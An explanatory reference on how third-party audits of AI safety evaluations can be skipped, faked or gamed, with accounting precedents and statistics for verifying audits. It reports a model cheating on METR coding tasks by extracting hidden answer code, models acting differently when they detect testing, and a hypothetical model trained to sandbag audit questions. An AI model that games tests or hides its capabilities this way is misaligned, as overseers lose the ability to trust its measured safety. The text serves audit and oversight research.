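# Gaming and Verifying Third-Party Audits of AI Safety Evaluations

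## What is audited, by whom, and what can go wrong

In a third-party audit of AI safety, someone outside the company that built an AI model (the developer) examines what the model can do or what the company says about its safety. Most such audits are based on an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, reported as a score or a judgement. The auditor is the outside person, organisation or AI system that performs or checks an evaluation and signs the result. The relying parties are the regulators, courts, insurers, customers and members of the public who act on the signed result, usually with no way of repeating the work behind it. A verifier may also check the auditor, but in AI this role is mostly unfilled.

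The auditors are a small and mixed group. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimated that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Some are specialist nonprofits, such as SecureBio, which works on biology. The consulting firm Accenture has an agreement to place evaluators inside the developer Anthropic. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models before release and have found problems that developers then fixed.

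Companies and governments relied more on these auditors in late 2026. In September, President Trump unveiled a document in which six AI companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and in November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become assessors inside the company, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. People reassured by such arrangements are trusting the auditors to do the work they sign for.

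### From a claim to a signature

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives this example of a claim an auditor may face: "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". Developers of the strongest models can no longer always say this. OpenAI determined that its flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, meets the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. The blogger thezvi quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* from the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes alongside a model. The safety claim then becomes that the model may know enough to help, but safeguards stop it from helping.

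SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. One of its tests asks a model to get genetic sequences past the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests and uses separate filters, known as classifiers, to block any answers it might give. With the filters off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request in this test, but the first GPT-6.2 Astra variant refused only 2.1%.

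After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a revised variant that refused everything even with the filters off. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would have stopped an ordinary user in either case. But SecureBio wanted the model itself to refuse as well, because a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to bypass its restrictions) could get past the filters, and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers.

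OpenAI was thus the first party to act on the audit. Outsiders could read SecureBio's summary on 2 December, two weeks after the release. The published account does not describe anyone verifying the audit. SecureBio compared its own conduct with AEF-1, a voluntary standard for independent evaluators. Its house rules commit it to disclose its access, funding and methods, but they do not provide for an outsider to repeat any of the tests.

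### What an evaluation is made of

An evaluation starts with tasks. SecureBio asks hard questions drawn from laboratory work and also sets longer assignments, such as rebuilding a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper that describes it. Developers also write their own tasks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of one in which the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for this task.

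A result also means little until the auditor says which version of the model produced it. In the GPT-6.2 case, SecureBio tested several variants built on the same underlying model, with different safeguards switched on. In the DNA screening test, a variant with no biological safeguards refused nothing, the first variant without filters refused about 2% of requests, and the variants with production safeguards refused all of them. The statement "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses" would therefore be true for only some of these runs.

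Elicitation is the effort spent on prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out what a model can do. OpenAI suggested ways of drawing out the model's full ability, while SecureBio kept the choice of method. The software around the model also matters. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* separately notes what an earlier OpenAI model scored without Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model write code and use tools. Weak elicitation produces a low score, which makes a model look safe on a test of dangerous capability. Elicitation is therefore where an auditor can save the most effort while giving the client the least cause to complain.

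Turning the model's answers into a score also involves choices. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical virology, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio excluded refused questions from that calculation. The figure therefore measures what the model knows when it answers, and is a poor guide to how much help a member of the public would get.

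A threshold then defines which scores, or patterns of scores, are too high. Thresholds normally come from the developer's own safety policy, and OpenAI itself judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had crossed the High threshold. SecureBio concluded only that the model performed strongly, with mixed changes and no distinct step up from earlier models. A sound test can still mislead at the step from score to conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure only general microbiology, in which case a reader learns little about weapons even from an accurate score.

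### Three jobs with one name

SecureBio ran its own evaluation, which is what most people picture when they hear that an outsider has audited a model. The word "audit" also covers two other jobs.

An auditor may instead check an evaluation that the developer has already run. The Frontier Model Forum calls this confirmation and says the auditor can re-run tests with the same prompts and scoring, study whether the tests measure what they are meant to measure, or trace the argument from the results to the safety claim. Re-running everything is expensive, so assessors more often pick results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes one such check of a developer's work. Transluce, one of the four organisations now working with OpenAI, will look for gaps and possible improvements in the company's own alignment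 evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend).

The remaining job concerns the company more than the model. Many developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which tests they will run and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outsider assess whether a company follows its own framework. It treats the framework's adequacy, or whether the framework is any good, as a separate question. A developer could comply fully with a weak policy. Reviews can also vary widely in depth. The paper's "minimalist" version relies on sources such as public documents and organisation charts, while its "comprehensive" version extends to staff interviews, monitoring systems and code.

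Writers disagree about whether these jobs belong together. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to cover both testing systems and verifying company claims, and add that auditing that meets their demanding definition does not yet exist. Buck, of the research group Redwood Research, finds the combination odd. He distinguishes generating facts (running a test, attacking a safeguard) from analysing evidence others have produced, and suspects the two require different skills and perhaps different organisations.

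Buck's distinction is useful for checking whether an auditor did the work. An auditor who runs 3,000 test questions through a model should have 3,000 answers on file, and a verifier can ask for them. An auditor who claims to have read a developer's safety argument closely may have only a few pages of notes, so the verifier may have to reread the argument to check that claim. Compliance reviews fall between these two cases because interviews leave records, but a tick on a checklist leaves almost none.

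### Three ways for an audit to fail

The rest of this reference is mainly about unperformed audits, in which an auditor certifies work that was not done, or not done to the extent stated. Reporting on AI auditors has so far found limited access and conflicts of interest rather than skipped work, so the following example is invented. An auditor agrees to ask a model 300 biology questions ten times each. It asks only 30 questions, once each, then reports a plausible percentage and signs for the full programme. The client has paid for 3,000 answers, but the auditor has collected only 30. A verifier can expose this by asking for the missing transcripts, or by repeating some of the tests and comparing the results.

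The words "to the extent stated" matter because they distinguish a small audit from a fake one. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days for its assessment. SecureBio reduced the scope and received only four days, although at least 20 are often necessary according to the AEF-1 standard. SecureBio disclosed all of this, as NPR reported. Readers may reasonably decide that the assessment was too limited to rely on much, but nobody has deceived them about what took place. A certificate that implied a full month of testing after the same four days would have deceived them.

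An auditor may also do the work but distort the result. In the standard example, recounted in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Proof that Andersen's staff had examined the books would not have solved this problem, because the firm stood to lose money by speaking up. The remedies therefore concern how auditors are funded and who controls the text of their reports. SecureBio, for example, does not accept funding that depends on its results or let developers redact unfavourable findings.

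In the remaining failure, the auditor is diligent and the developer cheats. Suppose a developer obtained an auditor's test questions during an earlier engagement and trained its model to do badly on them. The auditor runs every question and honestly reports a low score. A verifier who repeats the work on the same model gets the same score and correctly clears the auditor, but the relying party is still deceived. SecureBio defends against this by withholding a set of tasks from all outsiders and comparing the model's results on those tasks with its results on the rest.

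Detecting other deceptions, such as giving auditors a tamer model than the one the developer means to release, requires access to the company itself. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance, and only at the highest can the auditor rule out significant deception. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. OpenAI's November programme shows how far current access falls short of those levels. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors from Apollo Research, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can see the company's internal messages.

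Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. This can mislead both the developer and the auditor even when both are honest, so better policing of auditors would not solve the problem.

### Why the work stays out of sight

The buyer of an audit and everyone who later relies on it receive a signed document with a conclusion. The auditor knows how many prompts it tried, how many runs it abandoned and how carefully anyone read the transcripts, but readers mostly have to take these things on trust.

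Some of this is just poor reporting. Brundage and colleagues, describing practice at the end of 2025, found that system cards often leave out the methods behind outside tests and sometimes do not name the evaluator. Contracts between developers and evaluators are typically confidential. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, under which developers would disclose what each evaluation tests, how it was run and how it informed their decisions. This would help readers judge the design of a test, but it would not by itself show that the test took place as described, since a dishonest auditor can falsify a form as easily as a report.

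Other secrecy has good reasons and will probably stay. Developers want to protect their trade secrets, and OpenAI's new assessors may publish only after the company has redacted confidential information. Auditors also keep secrets, because developers can train on published test questions and some biological findings are too dangerous to publish. Buck calls the result "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. The auditor bases a conclusion on private facts, and the reader cannot see how the auditor reached it.

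Readers who can't see an auditor's work can sometimes infer from the findings that it was done. In the GPT-6.2 case, SecureBio reported a specific fault that OpenAI could reproduce, and OpenAI changed the model. An auditor who had skipped the test would have been unlikely to find that fault. If SecureBio had instead reported that refusals worked as before, readers could not have told from that statement whether anyone had run the test.

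## Why an auditor would sign without doing the work

When no one else sees an auditor's work, the auditor can often skip it without anyone noticing. The motive to skip it comes mostly from the ordinary way companies buy audits.

### How companies buy audits

The developer usually chooses its own auditor. It may want one that is skilled and discreet, or one that is quick and unlikely to find anything, and outsiders cannot tell which. Financial auditors work under detailed rules about whom they may audit. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay by the nonprofit Fathom, reports that AI auditing has no equivalent. Many evaluators also do business with the companies whose systems they might evaluate.

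The developer also pays the auditor. Even if the developer offers no bribe for a favourable result, a flat fee gives the auditor a reason to skip testing. The fee is the same whether the auditor works for twenty days or two, so each day of testing it skips adds to its profit.

An auditor that reports a serious fault may delay a launch, and the developer can hire someone else for the next model. Few developers build frontier models, so losing one as a client may take away a large part of the auditor's income. The auditor therefore has more than a single fee at stake when it decides how hard to look for faults.

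Competition can also push the price of an evaluation below the cost of doing it properly. In an invented example, a proper evaluation costs an auditor $100,000, and a rival offers an evaluation for $60,000. If the developer cannot tell the two apart, or does not care to, the honest auditor can win the contract only by matching that price and losing $40,000. An auditor that spends $5,000 on a small sample and a well-written report would make $55,000 at the same price. Economists found pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat charging less than proper work would cost.

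Harm from a false certificate comes late and falls mostly on other people. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl points out that lenders and shareholders bear much of the loss when a company's accounts are wrong. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined only $745,000. In AI, the auditor could be even further removed from the people harmed, since the victims of a model that helped someone make a weapon would probably have no connection to either the developer or the auditor.

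These pressures are weaker when the developer wants to know the answer. OpenAI used SecureBio's finding about DNA screening to fix a model before release, and a made-up report would have been useless for that. The danger is greatest when a company needs the certificate mainly to show to someone else, such as a customer, a licensing body or a court. Both cases below come from such markets.

### From a shortcut to an empty certificate

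An auditor can drift into fraud without anyone proposing it. Take again the invented auditor who agreed to ask a model 300 biology questions ten times each. In the first year it does so. In the second year the release date is close, so it asks each question three times. The percentage barely moves and the client does not complain. When the contract comes up for renewal, the auditor bases its bid on what the work cost last time, so the new fee covers only three repeats. Next the developer releases a minor update, and the auditor reuses most of the old answers because the model has hardly changed. Eventually someone changes the model name and date on last year's report and sends it off.

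At each step the auditor has compared its work with the previous year's, when it should have compared it with what the certificate describes. The lower price also makes the decline hard to reverse, because an auditor that went back to 3,000 answers would have to explain why its fee had tripled. The overall quality of audits can fall even if no individual auditor gets worse, because careless auditors will sign a growing share of the certificates if those who do the full work keep losing bids.

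### BF Borgers: an established case

In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the accounting firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud for doing much the same as the auditor at the end of that story. The SEC (2024) found that staff, at Borgers's direction, copied workpapers (the records an auditor keeps of its tests and reasoning) from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as current. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and falsely stated that Borgers and a quality-control reviewer had reviewed and approved the work.

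From January 2021 to June 2023, the firm's deficient audits and reviews went into more than 1,500 filings with the regulator. The firm had 369 clients whose filings used its work in that period, and at least 75% of those filings relied on work that fell short of professional standards. In more than 500 filings, the firm's audit reports falsely claimed to meet those standards. Some of the deficient audits may have involved some work, so the figures do not show how many involved none. But the law firm King & Spalding's *SEC Ordered Permanent Suspensions and Civil Penalties of $14 Million* (2024) notes that Borgers was his firm's only audit partner. The deficient work went into about 50 filings a month on average, and he could hardly have supervised that many properly.

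BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Together, the fines come to a little over $9,000 per affected filing, which a firm might regard as a business expense. The permanent ban on practising before the SEC was a heavier penalty because it ended this part of the business.

The clients may not have wanted an audit like this, since the SEC also charged the firm with falsely telling them that its work would meet the standards. They still faced consequences. In a staff statement, the SEC (2024) reminded companies that they had four business days to report the resignation or dismissal of BF Borgers as their auditor. The law firm Debevoise (2024) expected investors' lawyers to look for new ways to sue the companies as well.

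The case also shows that written rules achieve little when nobody enforces them in time. American auditors already had to follow professional standards, keep records and get a second review. BF Borgers produced records that made it appear to have met all these requirements, and did so for at least two and a half years.

### Delve: an allegation

A newer case involves SOC 2 reports, which large business customers often request from their software suppliers. In each report, an independent accountant states whether the supplier's security measures are sound. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells a platform that helps companies prepare for these audits. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) put Delve's valuation at $300 million.

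In March 2026 an anonymous former client who had compared notes with others accused the company of faking the process. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) bases the accusation on a publicly accessible spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of clients' reports. The best-known claim, as the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights put it, is that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

The count behind that claim is narrower because DeepDelver searched the files for particular sentences. One, about security software that scans devices automatically, appeared in 493 of the 494 files, and an ungrammatical one about security policies appeared in 492. These sentences come from the part of the report that is supposed to describe the client's own security. The searches are good evidence of a shared template, but they do not prove that an auditor skipped the work. Delve replied that every compliance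 platform uses policy templates.

DeepDelver's claims about the auditors' conclusions are harder to explain away. Of the 494 reports, 259 were of a type that requires the auditor to test whether each security measure worked over a period of time. All 259 stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because there had been none, and the same word was missing from that sentence each time. All 259 also stated that the client had made no significant change to its key staff, and answered a question about cyber insurance with a remark about cyber incidents. Some drafts already contained test results and a favourable verdict before the client had supplied a signature or a description of its company. If that is accurate, whoever wrote the verdicts cannot have based them on the evidence.

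DeepDelver alleges that the audit firms then simply signed, and that two firms handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months. The leaked files are weakest as evidence that the firms simply signed. Delve's chief executive described the files to clients as drafts, and an auditor could in principle have tested everything afterwards and corrected the text. The firms' own workpapers would show whether they did.

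Delve denies the accusation. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that it does not conduct audits or issue reports, and only helps customers prepare. On 3 April its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech. But the chief executive also wrote that the company "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. Delve offered customers free repeat audits and said it had dropped audit firms that did not meet its standards. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. As of late 2026, no court, regulator or other authority appears to have made a finding against Delve or confirmed an investigation.

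DeepDelver's account of being a customer also gives only one side of the story, but it is unusually frank about why a client might go along with an empty audit. The account says Delve first asked for $15,000, then came down to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour security test when the client mentioned a competitor. The client adopted policies it knew to be untrue because it had no time to rewrite them. When it worried that this could never pass an audit, Delve's staff replied that no customer had ever failed one. That record reassured the client, though it should alarm anyone who relies on the reports.

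### Credit ratings: real work, bent conclusions

The credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are the usual example of the danger of auditors being paid by their clients, but they failed in a different way. Banks bundled loans into packages and paid an agency to rate how safe each package was. If an agency hesitated to give the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. Scholl argues that the agencies followed their incentives. A strict agency would have lost market share immediately, while penalties for lenient ratings would arrive only a decade or so later and would never be large enough to threaten the firm.

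The agencies did examine the packages, but competition distorted their judgement of how risky the packages were. As with Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, proof that the analysts had done their work would not have exposed the problem. The ratings case is therefore good evidence that paying clients can buy leniency, but weak evidence that they can buy certificates without any examination. The BF Borgers case is better evidence for that.

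### Would licensed auditors compete to be lenient?

These precedents matter for AI because several writers want licensed private auditors to compete for developers' business. Freedman has proposed such a scheme, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have described a similar one. In outline, a government sets the required outcomes and licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that certify AI developers. A developer that joins must get a certificate from an IVO and receives partial protection from lawsuits in return. An IVO that fails to secure the required outcomes can lose its licence.

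Scholl expects the IVOs to compete on speed and cost while applying the least demanding rules the government will accept. He notes that the government also certified the rating agencies, and that did not help. He adds that some of an AI developer's customers may not object to weak rules. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because a fire would destroy their own property. A company buying an AI model may see a lightly tested one as having more features, since most of the damage from a disaster would fall on others.

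The scheme's supporters rely on the licence to deter careless certification, because an IVO that certifies carelessly risks its whole business, and that risk ought to outweigh the profit from any one client. Hadfield and Clark would also let the private regulator impose real penalties on developers, a power that Scholl says Fathom's version lacks. Fathom also points to older professions. Laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories test products for the companies that make them, and consumers trust the UL mark on household appliances. Accounting acquired standards, licences and clear liability, mostly after scandals.

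The two sides disagree less about reputation than the dispute suggests. Fathom itself says that AI auditing currently relies on reputation and personal networks, and that this will not work as the field grows. It quotes Shea Brown, head of the auditing firm BABL AI, saying that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". The main disagreement is over whether a licence can do what reputation alone cannot.

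The threat of punishment deters auditors only if the government finds out about bad audits and is willing to act. The threat can be real, since the accounting firm BF Borgers lost its right to practise. But Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. There are only a few dozen AI evaluators in the world, and only a handful can test the strongest models, so a regulator might hesitate to close one of that handful.

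Finding out is harder still if the government judges IVOs by outcomes, because the outcomes that matter most are rare. Suppose careful auditing cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. These figures are invented, and generous to the auditors. A careful IVO would then have about a 95% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and one that did no work would have about a 90% chance. The government could learn almost nothing from a clean ten-year record about which kind of IVO it had licensed. The licence can deter empty audits only if someone inspects the work itself.

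### When reputation works

Reputation restrains an auditor when the people who choose auditors want good work and learn about bad work soon enough. Household appliance testing comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. As Fathom observes, a physical product generally behaves the same way from day to day, so another laboratory can repeat the test, and a fault in a toaster may show up within weeks. An AI model changes with every update, and the feared event may never happen.

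Arthur Andersen did lose its reputation and its clients after Enron collapsed, but only once the failure was public, which was too late for Enron's investors. Developers also choose their auditors, so an auditor may do better with a reputation among developers for being easy to work with than with a public reputation for being strict.

Researchers have begun to simulate such markets because nobody can rerun a real one under different rules. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) models six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each developer has a true level of ability in six areas, such as coding and safety. The evaluator publishes scores based on noisy measurements of those abilities, and the other players see the scores but not the abilities. Over 40 rounds, developers decide where to invest, customers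 switch between developers, and funders move their money. The organisations' strategic decisions are made by language models in some runs and by fixed rules in others.

Dave and colleagues mention evaluators' conflicts of interest and list evaluator independence among the questions that such a model could help to study. Their main experiment, however, varies whether the evaluator keeps its test questions private. Keeping them private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The basic model is also of little use for studying audits that were never performed, because each new score starts from a real measurement. They present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses rather than predictions, and they ran the language-model version too few times to draw statistical conclusions. The simulation does not settle whether competition makes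 auditors lenient.

*The Delve Scandal*, a law firm commentary on Mondaq, warns that companies may accept SOC 2 reports without examining their scope or methods, and may care more about how quickly a supplier got certified than how rigorously. In DeepDelver's account, the certificate lost its value only with customers who asked to see the work behind it. Many large companies never opened the report and simply ticked a box. Others asked for the security test and the risk assessment. The certified client had never had the security test, and its risk assessment was a stock document, so it could not answer honestly without endangering the sale. It lost several deals while those customers' reviews dragged on.

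## Why an unperformed evaluation is hard to tell from a real one

An inspector who doubts a factory's pollution report can measure emissions from the same chimney with a calibrated probe. The second reading will differ somewhat from the first because emissions change with the fuel and the day's production, but anyone can check the instruments used. A bank balance is even easier to verify because the accountant can write to the bank, which will confirm what the client held on 31 December even if the client has since emptied the account.

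No instrument can directly measure how much help an AI model could give to someone building a weapon. The auditor sets tasks, watches what the model does and infers the danger from its behavior. A verifier who repeats the tasks may get a different result even if the auditor did everything properly.

### The same test gives different answers

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran models ten times on the same 500 programming tasks without changing any settings. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. One model's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% with its "temperature" set to zero, which makes a model always pick the most likely next word and should in theory remove this variation.

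Results from identical runs can vary by more than the difference an auditor wants to measure. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays 584 times. In the part of the study with the most repeats, they compared six pairings of an agent with a model. Identical runs of a typical pairing varied more than the six averages did, and comparisons based on three runs each put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. But when they re-ran a finished program, its score was almost the same. A verifier can therefore re-score saved work reliably, but can't make a model produce the same work again.

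The model may also have changed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the names of the models they used, but the hosting companies chose which build to serve under each name, and the study has no record of which. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Some versions disappear. To repeat SecureBio's first DNA-screening test of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, a verifier would need the early variant that OpenAI replaced before release.

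The reported result also depends on how attempts are scored. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. An auditor could honestly report any of these figures as a measure of what the agent can do. An auditor who invented a figure therefore has several plausible ways to explain why it doesn't match the verifier's result.

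### Why doing little produces good news

Weak elicitation lowers a model's score on a test for dangerous capabilities, so an auditor can get a reassuring result by doing little. An auditor who did nothing and wrote "no concerning capability found" would report the same finding as an honest auditor who had tested a harmless model.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much the auditor's effort matters in tests of hacking ability. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a limit of 2 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and might reach 30% with a limit of 50 million. Raising the limit takes money but little skill. The average run at 50 million tokens cost about $10, so 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost around $10,000. An auditor paid a flat fee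 could keep most of that money by setting a low limit.

A low limit can also be an honest choice. AISI itself used a cap of 2.5 million tokens in one series of tests so that it could compare models over time, and it stated that the cap understates what they can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap to 50 million increased the length of hacking task that the strongest models could complete 80% of the time. Measured by how long a skilled human would need, that length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

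A very low score does not prove that the tester skipped the evaluation. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes hacking tests on which Meta's model scored 5%. Other researchers repeated them with better elicitation and got 100%. The model was not in fact dangerous, but Meta's tests could not have shown that, so their result was no better than a guess even though Meta had run them.

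Nobody has settled how much elicitation is enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that further improvement is always possible, so there is no obvious place to stop. OpenAI's safety framework ties the amount of elicitation to the resources of likely attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates this approach fairly well but asks for specifics, such as how much computing power to use. Without such a figure, an auditor who stops early can defend the decision as a matter of judgement.

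But extra effort does not always raise the score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks and found that more tokens raised scores a lot in hacking and mathematics but much less in some other areas. On a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. An auditor can therefore raise the token budget in steps and report the score at each one. If the score has stopped rising, the reader has some reason to think that more tokens would not have changed it. An auditor who never ran the evaluation could still invent these scores, but would have to get more numbers right than if they reported only one.

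An unperformed evaluation is hardest to tell from a real one when the harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a reader can learn from a test that finds no harm. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, an auditor who runs a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used set AdvBench, has only about a 0.5% chance of seeing no harm, so a false clean report is easy to expose. If the model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, that chance rises to about 59%. An auditor who runs the test will then usually submit the same clean report as one who doesn't, and a verifier who repeats all 520 prompts will probably see no harm either.

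Kaur also shows that counting prompts is a poor way to judge effort, because an auditor could run thousands of them and learn less than from one skilled attack. Suppose a skilled attack draws a harmful answer from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. Suppose also that dangerous models answer one ordinary prompt in 1,000 harmfully, and acceptable models one in 2,000. A single failure of the skilled attack is then as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts.

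### When a safeguard has to pass

If missing cases count as failures, an auditor who skips cases in a capability test lowers the model's score and makes it look safer. Skipping cases has the opposite effect when the developer must prove that a safeguard works. Suppose a filter has to block at least 95% of harmful requests before a model can go on sale. If the auditor skips half the cases, the filter cannot score above 50%, and the auditor would have to invent successes for it to pass.

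The reversal does less to stop auditors from choosing easy cases. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" as a typical claim and notes that companies usually withhold the prompts. An auditor who sent only crude requests might get 94% from a filter that a patient attacker could beat in an afternoon. When the auditor's job is to break the safeguard, low effort again makes the safeguard look good, because someone who gives up after an hour will probably report that it held.

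For capability tests, *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes that developers show a large margin of safety, because later improvements could make a weak model dangerous. This is a sensible guard against honest underestimates, but it offers little protection against an auditor who skips the test and reports a near-zero score, since that score would show the largest margin.

### What each kind of fake leaves behind

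An unperformed evaluation can take several forms, and a check that exposes one may miss another.

| What the auditor did | What a verifier may find | Why this may prove little |
|---|---|---|
| Ran no test | No transcripts, and no matching traffic on the developer's servers | The developer holds the traffic records and may not want to share them |
| Relabelled the developer's figures | Scores that match the developer's to the decimal | The developer's real transcripts can pass for the auditor's |
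| Reused an old report | The same numbers or mistakes as last time | Similar models can get similar scores |
| Made far fewer attempts than stated | Missing transcripts, or percentages that only a small sample could give | The average may hardly change |
| Tested a different model version | A wrong version number in the records | One model name can cover several builds |

A report without numbers is the easiest to fake. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example "External red team found no CBRN uplift above threshold", meaning that outside testers did not find that the model gave more than a set amount of extra help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies almost never publish the method behind such a statement or the reasons for the threshold. An auditor could write it in a minute without running a test, and a verifier who ran a second test would have no figure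 to compare with the result.

Variation between runs can help expose copied scores. Repeat runs of a 500-task test often differ by a point or more, so an auditor who matches the developer's scores exactly on a dozen tests probably did not run them. But the auditor could hide the copying by changing each score a little.

The effect of cutting attempts depends on the scoring. If the report gives the average success per attempt, one attempt per task gives the same expected score as ten, with more noise. If a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, fewer attempts lower the score. For the agent described above, cutting five attempts to one would lower it from 52.9% to 34.4%. In a test of a dangerous capability, an understated score benefits the client. A careless auditor might still be caught, because 30 answers can only give percentages that are multiples of about 3.3.

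Testing the wrong version is probably the hardest to prove, because the auditor did real work and has real transcripts. A verifier who tests the right version may get a very different score, but this can also happen if the original test was honest and the host has since changed the build. Reliable logs would settle many of these cases.

### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even an auditor who did all the work may be unable to say what the result was. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths and estimates its "50% time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people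 between a few minutes and a day.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The second estimate's interval is so wide partly because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

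METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. Suppose instead that one auditor had reported 11.3 hours and a verifier had got 71 hours. Both could be honest, even though their results differ by a factor of six. A verifier can narrow the gap by holding the auditor to a scoring rule fixed in advance, but someone must still read the transcripts and decide which attempts involved cheating. An auditor who didn't read them would count the cheating as success and report the most alarming figure, so skipping the work does not always favour the client.

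METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its best rivals. It based this on scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, so an auditor who had run no tests could have written the same conclusion. METR's account of how the model cheated is better evidence that METR ran tests, because OpenAI could compare that account with its own records.

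### Re-running 50 tasks

Despite these difficulties, re-running an evaluation can expose a large enough lie. Suppose an auditor reports that a model succeeds on 5% of dangerous tasks, but the stated method would give 15%. A verifier picks 50 tasks at random, runs each once by that method, and flags the auditor if the model succeeds on six or more. That threshold falls between the 2.5 successes expected if the report is right and the 7.5 expected if the true rate is 15%.

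If each task has the same chance of success p and the results are independent, the probability of exactly k successes is

C(50, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(50 − k),

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 50. At p = 0.05, the probabilities of zero to five successes are 0.077, 0.202, 0.261, 0.220, 0.136 and 0.066. They add up to about 0.96, which leaves about 0.04 for six or more. This is the false-alarm probability, the chance of wrongly flagging an honest auditor. At p = 0.15, the probabilities of zero to five successes add up to only 0.22. The detection probability, the chance of exposing the false report, is therefore about 0.78.

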